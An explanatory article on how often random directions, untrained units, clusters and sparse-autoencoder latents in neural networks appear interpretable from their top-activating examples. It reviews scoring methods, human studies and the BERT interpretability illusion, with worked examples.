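# How often random directions, clusters and neurons look interpretable

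## Neurons, directions, clusters and the scores given to them

Interpretability research tries to find out what the internal parts of a neural network represent. Researchers usually study a part by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme, such as dogs or money. Large networks have too many parts for people to examine one by one, so researchers often have language models describe the themes and check the descriptions. But both people and language models can find a theme in the top inputs of a part that has no particular meaning, such as a random direction or a component of an untrained network. Several groups have measured how often this happens. The more often it does, the weaker a theme is as evidence that a part is meaningful.

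### One number per input

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A language model produces one such vector at every layer for every token (a word or a piece of a word). In a transformer, the design behind current language models, researchers mostly take these vectors from the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, or from the hidden layer of an MLP, the block of simple neurons inside each transformer layer. Even in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, the residual stream has 512 entries, and nobody can make sense of such a list directly. Interpretability researchers therefore look at one number at a time. They can study any rule that assigns a single number to each input. Such a rule is called a unit, and the number is the unit's activation.

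The simplest unit is a neuron, which is one coordinate of the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for layers where the architecture gives the coordinates a special role, usually by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. The residual stream has no preferred coordinates, because rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that follow would give the same model with different coordinates.

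A direction is a vector of length one in activation space. Its activation is the projection of the activation vector onto it, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates. A neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Researchers draw random directions either uniformly over the sphere or by matching the covariance of the real activations, which makes high-variance directions more likely.

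The k-means algorithm sorts activation vectors into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each vector to the cluster with the nearest mean, recomputes the means, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Each cluster's mean is called its centroid. Each input gets one number per cluster, which measures how close the input's activation vector is to that centroid.

The remaining kind of unit comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) write the reconstruction as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where x is the activation vector, b a constant vector, dᵢ the direction of entry i and fᵢ its activation. Each entry is a latent, though many papers call it a "feature", a word they also use for the concept it may stand for.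 To get fᵢ, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. The standard form of training, which Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps most latents at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

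A made-up layer with three neurons illustrates all four rules. Its activation vectors on two inputs are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2).

| Unit | Rule | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | first coordinate | 3 | 1 |
| Direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) | weighted sum of coordinates | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Centroid (3, 0, 0) | minus the distance to it | −1 | −2.83 |
| SAE latent | same weighted sum, minus 2, negatives set to zero | 0.6 | 0 |

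Each unit ranks the first input above the second. An inspection requires only a ranking, so it works equally well whether or not the unit means something.

### Monosemantic and polysemantic units

A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept that a person can recognise, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which is evidence that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle property shared by cats and cars. In the small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

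The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in toy networks that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts occurred often, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one active concept looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does less harm as concepts become rarer. Neurons and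 random directions in such a layer each overlap with several concepts, and the inputs that rank highest on a random direction may well come from the concept it overlaps with most. Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues still found them in models trained so that superposition could not occur, because a neuron that covers two concepts ambiguously can reduce prediction error more than one that covers a single concept cleanly.

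### Reading a unit from its top examples

To inspect a unit by hand, a researcher runs a large corpus through the network, records the unit's activation on every token, and ranks the passages by their highest activation. The top passages are called the max-activating examples. The researcher reads the first ten or twenty, usually with the activating tokens highlighted, and asks whether one short phrase describes them all. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustration with the highlighted words "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A reader would label the unit "common idioms" and count it as interpretable.

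The procedure is the same for an image network, except that the researcher looks at pictures. Olah and colleagues used it on neurons that seem to detect curves, and found that the strongest activations came from curves in the expected orientation and moderate ones from less perfect curves. They also drew synthetic curves, rotated the example images to see when the neurons stopped firing, and identified a curve-detecting algorithm in the weights. For most units, researchers look only at the top examples.

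A unit's top-activating passages show only a small part of what it responds to. Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE latent whose top passages all concern buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects. Passages drawn from its whole range of activation also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. For another latent, though, the top passages were plainly about food, while a wider sample produced only a vague description about prepositions and articles.

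### Scores from language models

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. One language model, the explainer, receives a unit's top examples and writes a description. Another, the scorer, receives only the description and some text, and predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token. The unit belongs to a third model, the subject. The researchers used GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, as the subject and the much larger GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer.

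Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE latents and spelled out each step:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the unit's activation on every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Select the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show 5 of them to GPT-4 with the activations attached, and ask when the unit fires.
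3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and have it predict the activations on 5 other highly activating fragments and 5 random ones.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and true activations.

The description is therefore based on 320 tokens out of 3.2 million. The test in step 3 uses a top-and-random set, which mixes high-activating passages with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, course notes on the work of Bills and colleagues, that neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample would contain hardly any activity to predict.

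Step 4 produces the simulation score, which is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the actual activations, 0 when the two have no linear relation, and negative when predictions tend to be high where the actual activations are low. For example, suppose a unit has the activations below on a six-token sentence, the explainer has described the unit as "words for animals", and the scorer predicts 9 for each animal and 0 elsewhere.

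| | Her | dog | chased | the | grey | cat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| True minus mean | −3 | 6 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 3 | |
| Predicted minus mean | −3 | 6 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 6 | |

Multiplying the last two rows entry by entry and adding the products gives 9 + 36 + 9 + 9 + 0 + 18 = 81. The squares of the true deviations sum to 72 and those of the predicted deviations to 108, so the score is 81 / √(72 × 108), or about 0.92. The description "colours", with a prediction of 6 on "grey" and 0 elsewhere, would score exactly 0, and "verbs", with 6 on "chased", would score −0.39. The description "dogs" misses both "grey" and "cat" but would still score 0.77, because the correlation depends heavily on the strongest token.

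Predictions unrelated to a unit get an average simulation score of 0, which is chance level. Real scores are often modest. Cunningham and colleagues report scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. The latent that scored 0.55 was described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", and the one that scored −0.11 as "actions performed by a subject or object".

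Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to produce a prediction for every token. Two cheaper tests use yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the scorer reads the description and several passages and marks the passages that should activate the unit. In fuzzing, the scorer reads passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens fit the description. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation.

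Because the scorer answers yes or no, the chance level depends on how the researcher counts the answers. In 2024, EleutherAI, the research group that developed the two tests, described a setup with 50 activating and 20 non-activating passages per latent. A scorer that always answers yes gets 50 of 70 right, or 71%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts and the share of non-activating ones that it rejects, so always answering yes scores (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%. Other groups, including Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report the area under the ROC curve (AUC or AUROC). This is the probability that the scorer rates a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5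 on both measures. Paulo and colleagues checked the chance level by pairing latents with random descriptions, using equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. The median accuracy was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing.

The scores measure somewhat different things. Across 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One latent, described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise the right sort of word when it was highlighted, but the description was too vague about context for it to pick out the right passages. Another latent, which responds to certain parts of web addresses, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer could easily tell a highlighted link from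 highlighted ordinary text, but in simulation it had to predict which part of the link would activate the latent.

### The base rate

Using a score as a test requires a pass mark. When OpenAI announced the work of Bills and colleagues, it singled out explanations that scored at least 0.8, which just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had. A person who reads top examples and decides that they share a theme is also applying a pass mark, though a less explicit one.

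The base rate of a test is the probability that a unit passes, given that it is a null unit:

base rate = P(pass | null)

A null is a unit or system that researchers have built to lack the property under test. The probability that a null passes the test anyway is the test's false-positive rate. In the best-known demonstration, a 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons. The analysis returned brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the complete analysis on a neural network that contains no relevant mechanism, to see whether it still produces an explanation. In a significance test at the 5% level, about one null comparison in twenty will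 pass. Nobody can calculate the corresponding figure for "a reader finds a common theme" in advance, so researchers have to run that test on null units and count how many pass.

The right null depends on the claim. A random direction in a trained network is a fair null for the claim that a particular neuron or latent is special, but a poor one for the claim that training created the structure, because the activations projected onto it still come from a trained network. Testing the second claim requires an untrained network or one with scrambled weights. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model and trained an SAE on the result. They got many latents that responded to a single token, and could find no sensible description for the others.

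The base rate also differs from the chance level of a score, which is the score a worthless description would get. A null unit gets the best description the explainer can find for it, so it may score above chance. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, an SAE with random weights had a median score of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, slightly above the 0.51 for random descriptions and well below the 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE. Other tests and other nulls give much narrower gaps between trained and null units.

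Suppose 80 out of 100 latents pass some test. If 5% of random directions also pass, the latents have something that random directions mostly lack. If 78% of random directions pass, the test hardly separates the two groups, and the 80 successes mainly show that it is easy to pass. Weighing a single pass by Bayes' rule therefore requires the pass rates for both latents and random directions.

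## Random directions and single neurons in image classifiers

Researchers first compared neurons with random directions in networks that classify images. By 2013, several groups had interpreted neurons in these networks by looking at the images that activated them most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues pointed out in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that this practice assumes single neurons, which are the coordinates of an activation vector, are better places to look for meaning than other directions in the same space. They tested this assumption by also looking at the images with the largest activations along random directions.

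### Rows of top images

Szegedy and colleagues searched held-out images for those with the highest activation, first on single neurons and then along random directions. They used a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and AlexNet, a classifier of photographs.

On MNIST, the top images for a neuron looked alike, and so did those for a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues gave neurons labels such as "lower round stroke" and "diagonal straight stroke", and random directions labels such as "lower left loop". One neuron seemed to respond to either an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction to either an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. The top photographs for AlexNet also seemed to share themes, both for neurons and for random directions. The researchers concluded that neurons are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer,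 and that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole.

The evidence for this was informal: a few rows of images, which for MNIST meant four for neurons and four for random directions. The researchers judged for themselves that each row was coherent. They reported no independent raters, no criterion for a shared theme and no count of directions that lacked one. Themes are also easy to find in MNIST, because it contains only ten digits and a direction that slightly favours one of them will return a row of near-identical images. The experiment shows that random directions can look meaningful, but it doesn't measure how often they do. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a unit's top images don't explain its behaviour on all other inputs.

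### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues used a fixed list of concepts instead of researchers' visual judgement to assess interpretability. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

Their method applies to convolutional layers, which compute every neuron at each position of a grid laid over the image. A neuron's output for one image is therefore a coarse map. The method has four steps:

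1. Record the maps of neuron k on every image in Broden, and find the activation level that only 0.5% of all positions exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the labels and keep the region above that level. This region is the neuron's mask, M_k(x).
3. Compare the mask with the region L_c(x) that carries the label of concept c.
4. Add up the overlaps across the dataset and divide by the total area that either region covers.

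The result is the intersection over union:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Both sums run over the images that have labels of the same category as c. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04, and labeled it with its best-matching concept. Suppose a neuron's mask covers 1,000 pixels and lamps cover 2,000, with 150 pixels in both. The IoU is 150 / 2,850, or about 0.053, so the neuron counts as a lamp detector even though 85% of its mask lies outside lamps. This threshold is lenient, but Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks.

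Crowd workers also checked the labels. They saw 15 highly activating image patches per neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For interpretable neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, mainly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns.

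Bau and colleagues used this score to test whether neurons line up with concepts more often than random directions do. Replacing the neurons with random directions should leave the number of detectors about the same if most directions in activation space line up with some concept, but reduce it if training has aligned concepts with the neurons in particular. They took the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes, which has 256 neurons, and multiplied its activation vectors by a random rotation matrix Q. Each coordinate of the rotated vector is the activation of a random direction, and the 256 directions are at right angles to each other, as the neurons' directions are.

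The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors, meaning distinct concepts that matched at least one unit. Bau and colleagues also applied the rotation gradually, using fractional powers Q^α that run from no rotation at α = 0 to the full rotation at α = 1. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew.

The rotation destroys no information, because later layers can undo it. In a longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network could learn from rotated activations. They retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet, and its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one for scenes and one for objects. Both lost detectors, and the scene network, which had more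 to begin with, lost more.

This was the first measurement of how far random directions fall short of neurons on a fixed test, but it is not quite a base rate, because a count of unique detectors gives the number of different concepts a layer covers. If 30 random directions all match "sky", they add only one to the count. The share of random directions that pass could therefore be more than a fifth of the share of neurons that pass.

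### Why random directions passed one test and failed the other

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported in *Feature Visualization* that, in their experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which fits both findings. They gave no rates, and they illustrated only random directions that they had hand-picked for looking interpretable.

The findings are compatible because the two tests measure different things. A reader of top images sees perhaps ten pictures and may use any theme that comes to mind. Network Dissection uses the top 0.5% of positions across a whole dataset and counts only the themes on its list. "Lower left loop" would earn no credit unless that phrase were on the list, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron matching an unlisted concept scores badly. Some of the lost detectors may therefore have been random directions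 with a theme that has no label in Broden.

Zhou and colleagues found that the two tests can give different results for the same unit. After the rotation, they looked for the direction that best matched the concept "head". Its top images were highly consistent, and a person would probably have accepted it as a head detector. Over the whole dataset, though, its IoU was lower than that of the best single neuron for heads. The direction responded most strongly to heads, but its moderately strong responses overlapped less with them. Top images don't show these weaker responses. They are also likely to look coherent for a geometric reason, since inputs far out along the same direction are often close to one another.

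### Asking people to predict activations

Neither study measured whether people learn anything true about a neuron from its top images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed a test whose answers can be scored as right or wrong. A participant sees nine images on one side of the screen that strongly activate a neuron, and nine on the other side that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, the query images. One activates the neuron strongly and the other weakly. The participant has to pick the one that activates it strongly, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing.

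The neurons came from InceptionV1, and each neuron's activation was the average of its activation map over the whole image. In an experiment with ten participants, accuracy was 92% when the reference images were photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the neuron, and close to 50% with no reference images. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. The researchers were testing the synthetic images and had included photographs only as a baseline.

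A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how much information they saw. When they saw only one strongly activating image as a reference, accuracy dropped to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. In the first experiment, participants did only slightly better on neurons selected for looking interpretable than on random neurons, and the difference wasn't significant. This gives some reassurance about published examples, but a study with ten participants could easily miss a moderate effect.

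Borowski and colleagues chose the most extreme query images to find the best performance people could reach. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task on a much larger scale and then made it harder. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 crowd workers on 767 units in nine models. About 30 people saw each unit.

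With photographs as references and extreme query images, all nine models scored around 80%, regardless of model or dataset size. They ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs did slightly worse. More accurate classifiers weren't more interpretable either.

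For the harder versions, the researchers kept the reference images but chose less extreme query images, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activation. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 images do, but accuracy dropped sharply even at that level in both models they tested, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easy version didn't reliably remain the best understood in the harder ones.

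Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distributions of activation had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme values. This is evidence against the objection that the harder images belong to a separate behaviour of the unit, which the references were never meant to illustrate. What people learn from top images seems to apply mainly to other top images, but a label such as "dog detector" implies much more.

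### A chance level above 50%

These experiments compared neurons with guessing but not with random directions, so they don't show whether 80% is high for a neuron. The comparison with guessing is also flawed, because a participant can answer correctly by looking only at the weakest images. If all nine show ears of corn and one of the query images does too, the other query image must be the answer, whatever the neuron responds to.

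Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They reran the task for two of the models from 2023, but replaced the images that activated each unit most strongly with images from the middle of its range, ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000. These images carry almost no information about what activates the unit. Participants still scored well above 50% on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and slightly above 50% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

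| Model | Accuracy with the strongest images | Accuracy with middle-ranked images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | 26 points |

The control involved 62 participants for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32, and both results were statistically significant. The true chance level of the task is therefore not 50%, and it differs between models. When each model is compared with its own chance level, ViT-B/32 looks more interpretable than ResNet-50, which reverses the original order. Subtracting the chance level is a rough correction because it assumes that what people learn from the strongest images adds to what they learn from the weakest. The original order was already fragile because the two models were only three points apart.

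### Replacing the participants with software

Human experiments are too expensive for whole networks, so researchers have built automatic versions of the task. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues did so in 2023, checking their score against the human data and applying it to directions found by k-means as well as neurons. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed in 2024 with *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Their score uses DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be a unit's strongest reference images, E⁻ its weakest, and q⁺ and q⁻ the strong and weak query images. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between q and the images in E. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

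p = σ(α · [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The researchers set the constant α to match the range of human scores. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

Across individual units, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The score also predicted the results of a new experiment on two models, in which 236 new participants found each model's 42 highest-scoring units much easier than randomly chosen units and its 42 lowest-scoring units much harder.

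Rearranging the formula shows that the software can use the same shortcut as the participants:

Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻) = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁺)] + [s(q⁻, E⁻) − s(q⁺, E⁻)]

The second bracket doesn't involve the strongest images, so a unit can score well because its weakest images resemble each other, even if its strongest images have nothing in common.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and better classifiers tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). They also tracked a ResNet-50 during training. Before training, its average was already above 0.5, and its units seemed to depend heavily on colour. The average jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suspect that the network first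 learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complicated ones that are harder to recognise.

The untrained network's above-chance score isn't surprising, because the score depends only on whether a unit's top images look alike. Random weights can preserve differences in colour, so an untrained unit may rank red images above blue ones.

All these scores depend on a unit's most extreme images, the ones that activate it most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a score that doesn't require a fixed top set. It averages the similarity of every pair of images in a large and varied collection, giving more weight to images that activate the unit strongly. Moderately activating images also count, so a unit whose top ten images all show heads would score lower if the next few hundred showed something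 else.

### Learned directions and newer models

The rotation test showed that neurons match more concepts than random directions, but other directions might do better. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with directions from a dictionary learned by non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates each activation vector as a sum of non-negative amounts of a few recurring patterns. In three experiments, 481 participants performed a version of the image-choice task. The learned directions were consistently easier to interpret than neurons, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The experiments controlled for the shortcut through the weakest images.

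In an exploratory comparison using an automatic score, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference between a layer's neurons and the latents of two kinds of SAE. This differs from the human result, but the two studies used different dictionaries and different judges, so they don't directly contradict each other. The human result deserves more weight on the question of what people can recognise, because it came from people and dealt with the shortcut.

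In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with a clicking task. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and showed participants a latent's top images, with heatmaps of where it was active, plus a synthetic image. One group then saw a single new photograph and clicked where they expected the latent to be active, so they couldn't succeed by ruling out a second image. A score of 50 means a click on a spot of average activity, and 100 means a click on the most active spot. Another group described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

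Two of the six models were trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on very large image collections without such labels and serve as a basis for many tasks. The larger label-trained model had a median clicking score of 86, and the foundation models of similar size scored lower (79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP and 71 for DINOv2). Interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of three vision tasks, in line with the earlier results on scale, although six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Latents that were active in small, well-defined regions were easier to interpret. A person who always clicked on the main object would probably also score above 50, so finding a base rate for this test would still require testing random directions.

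The confidence ratings are the most relevant to judging units by eye. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, averaging 3.68 out of 5. Yet its latents had the lowest clicking score of the six models and the least agreement between different people's descriptions of the same latent.

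## Neurons and random directions in BERT, read from their top sentences

In the image experiments, random directions often had coherent top images, but the researchers did not count how often a person finds a theme in them. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did so for text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They also inspected the same units on several corpora and found that a unit's apparent meaning often depends on the corpus searched.

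### Top sentences from four corpora

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It reads a whole sentence at once, and its tokenizer adds a special token at the start. Researchers often use this token's activation vector as a summary of the sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took the vector from the last of BERT-base's 12 layers and called each of its 768 entries a neuron. Their sentences came from questions on the website Quora, the question-answering dataset QNLI, Wikipedia, and a collection of books.

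For each neuron or random direction, two annotators read the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activations and looked for a pattern. As a control, they also read sets of ten random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Sets in which both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

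The base rate of this test is therefore 82%. Since neurons pass about equally often, finding a pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences gives no reason to think that the neuron is special. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, draws the same conclusion from these figures. However, the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between neurons and random directions extends about 20 percentage points either way, so neurons could have a moderate advantage that was not detected here. The gap between either group and random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

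The tie is also less surprising given that the output of BERT's last layer belongs to the residual stream, where there is little reason to expect individual coordinates to be special. (There is some reason, because BERT rescales each coordinate separately at the end of every layer.) The neurons that beat random directions in Network Dissection came from a convolutional layer, which applies a nonlinearity to each coordinate. We therefore can't infer from the BERT result whether neurons inside an MLP would also tie with random directions. The result does show that a reader of top sentences will find a pattern in most random directions of this layer.

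### One neuron, three descriptions

The pattern in a neuron's top sentences can change with the corpus, as it does for neuron 221. Its top ten sentences in one corpus suggest a clear description, and a researcher who looked only at that corpus would have been confident in it. The top ten in a second corpus suggest a different description just as clearly, and those in a third suggest another. The three descriptions are incompatible, although the neuron, model and inspection method are the same each time.

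Other neurons behaved similarly. Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The average would be at most 1 if each neuron had a single meaning that held everywhere, and about 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 if every corpus produced its own pattern and 80% of sets had one. The observed average is closer to 3.2, so most of these descriptions apply to a neuron within one corpus, and a researcher can't tell from that corpus alone whether they apply anywhere else.

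### Why the sentences share a theme

Part of the explanation is that annotators sometimes see patterns in unrelated sentences. The control with random sentences measures how often this happens. If annotators found such patterns equally often in top sentences, this would account for 14 of the 82 percentage points for random directions, or about one pattern in six. The rest must come from real similarities among the sentences.

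Bolukbasi and colleagues trace these similarities to two properties of the activation space. One is that each corpus fills only part of the space. They used a linear support vector machine, which tries to separate groups of vectors with flat boundaries, and found that the corpora occupy separable regions. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, had found something similar without giving the algorithm any labels. They took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources (film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, the Koran and software manuals), averaged BERT-base's last-layer vectors over each sentence, and sorted the results into five clusters. 88% of the sentences came from their cluster's most common source. Many of the exceptions made sense, such as the subtitle "Joseph, go in peace, and the Lord be with you", which was placed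 in the Koran cluster.

A unit's pattern changes between corpora because the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region each time. Ten sentences from Wikipedia alone have something in common because of the other property, local coherence, which means that sentences close together in the space tend to resemble one another. Any method that selects ten neighbouring sentences will therefore return a theme, whether or not the direction used to select them means anything.

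Some directions may represent a concept across the whole space. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for them by checking whether any tokens become steadily more common as activation rises along a direction. A real gradient should appear in moderate activations as well as extreme ones, and in different corpora. Such directions can't account for most of the patterns, because with an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron, few neurons can have one constant meaning.

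### The geometry of a top ten

Local coherence produces a theme only if a unit's top examples lie close together. A simple model shows when they do. Suppose the activation vectors form clusters, so that each vector is x = μ + e, where μ is the centre of its cluster and e is its deviation from that centre. The activation along a direction v is then

v · x = v · μ + v · e

The first term, v · μ, is the same for every member of a cluster. If the cluster centres are far apart compared with the deviations, this term determines the ranking, so for any v the top examples come from the cluster with the largest v · μ.

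A made-up corpus has 5,000 sentences in five clusters of 1,000, and its activation vectors have only two entries. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has no special connection to any of the topics.

| Cluster | Centre | Projection of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Football | (4, 2) | 4.0 |
| Recipes | (−1, 4) | 2.6 |
| Legal notices | (3, −2) | 0.2 |
| Song lyrics | (−4, 1) | −1.6 |
| Weather | (−2, −5) | −5.2 |

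Suppose the sentences in each cluster are normally distributed around its centre with standard deviation σ. The projections of the centres have a standard deviation of 3.2. The next table gives the expected number of football sentences in the top ten. Ten sentences drawn at random would contain two on average.

| Spread within clusters (σ) | Share of variance that lies between clusters | Football sentences in the top ten |
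|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 91% | 9.9 |
| 2 | 72% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 7.1 |
| 8 | 14% | 5.1 |

With σ = 2, a reader would see about nine football sentences and one recipe, and would probably label the direction "football". This amount of clustering is realistic, because *stefanhex's shortform* reports that k-means clusters explain 72–87% of the variance in a set of language-model activations. But those figures come from thousands of clusters, so the furthest cluster would often have close neighbours, and the theme could be broader than a single cluster.

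The effect of each quantity follows from comparing two clusters of equal size and spread. Let their centres project to a and b, with a the larger. At activation level t, members of the further cluster outnumber members of the nearer one by a factor of

exp[(a − b)(t − (a + b)/2) / σ²]

The factor grows with t and with the gap between the centres, and shrinks as the clusters spread out. In the example with σ = 2, the tenth-highest sentence has an activation of about 8.7, and at that activation football sentences outnumber recipes by nearly 7 to 1.

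The cutoff t rises when the corpus gets larger or when the researcher reads fewer examples. What matters is the fraction of the corpus that the researcher reads, so ten sentences out of 500 would be about as mixed as 100 out of 5,000. With σ kept at 2:

| Sentences read | Corpus size | Share about football |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 61% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 81% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 89% |
| 10 | 500,000 | 95% |

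Searching a larger corpus with the same mix of text therefore makes a meaningless direction look more consistent. Reading further down the ranking makes it look less consistent, which is one reason to also judge units on their weaker activations.

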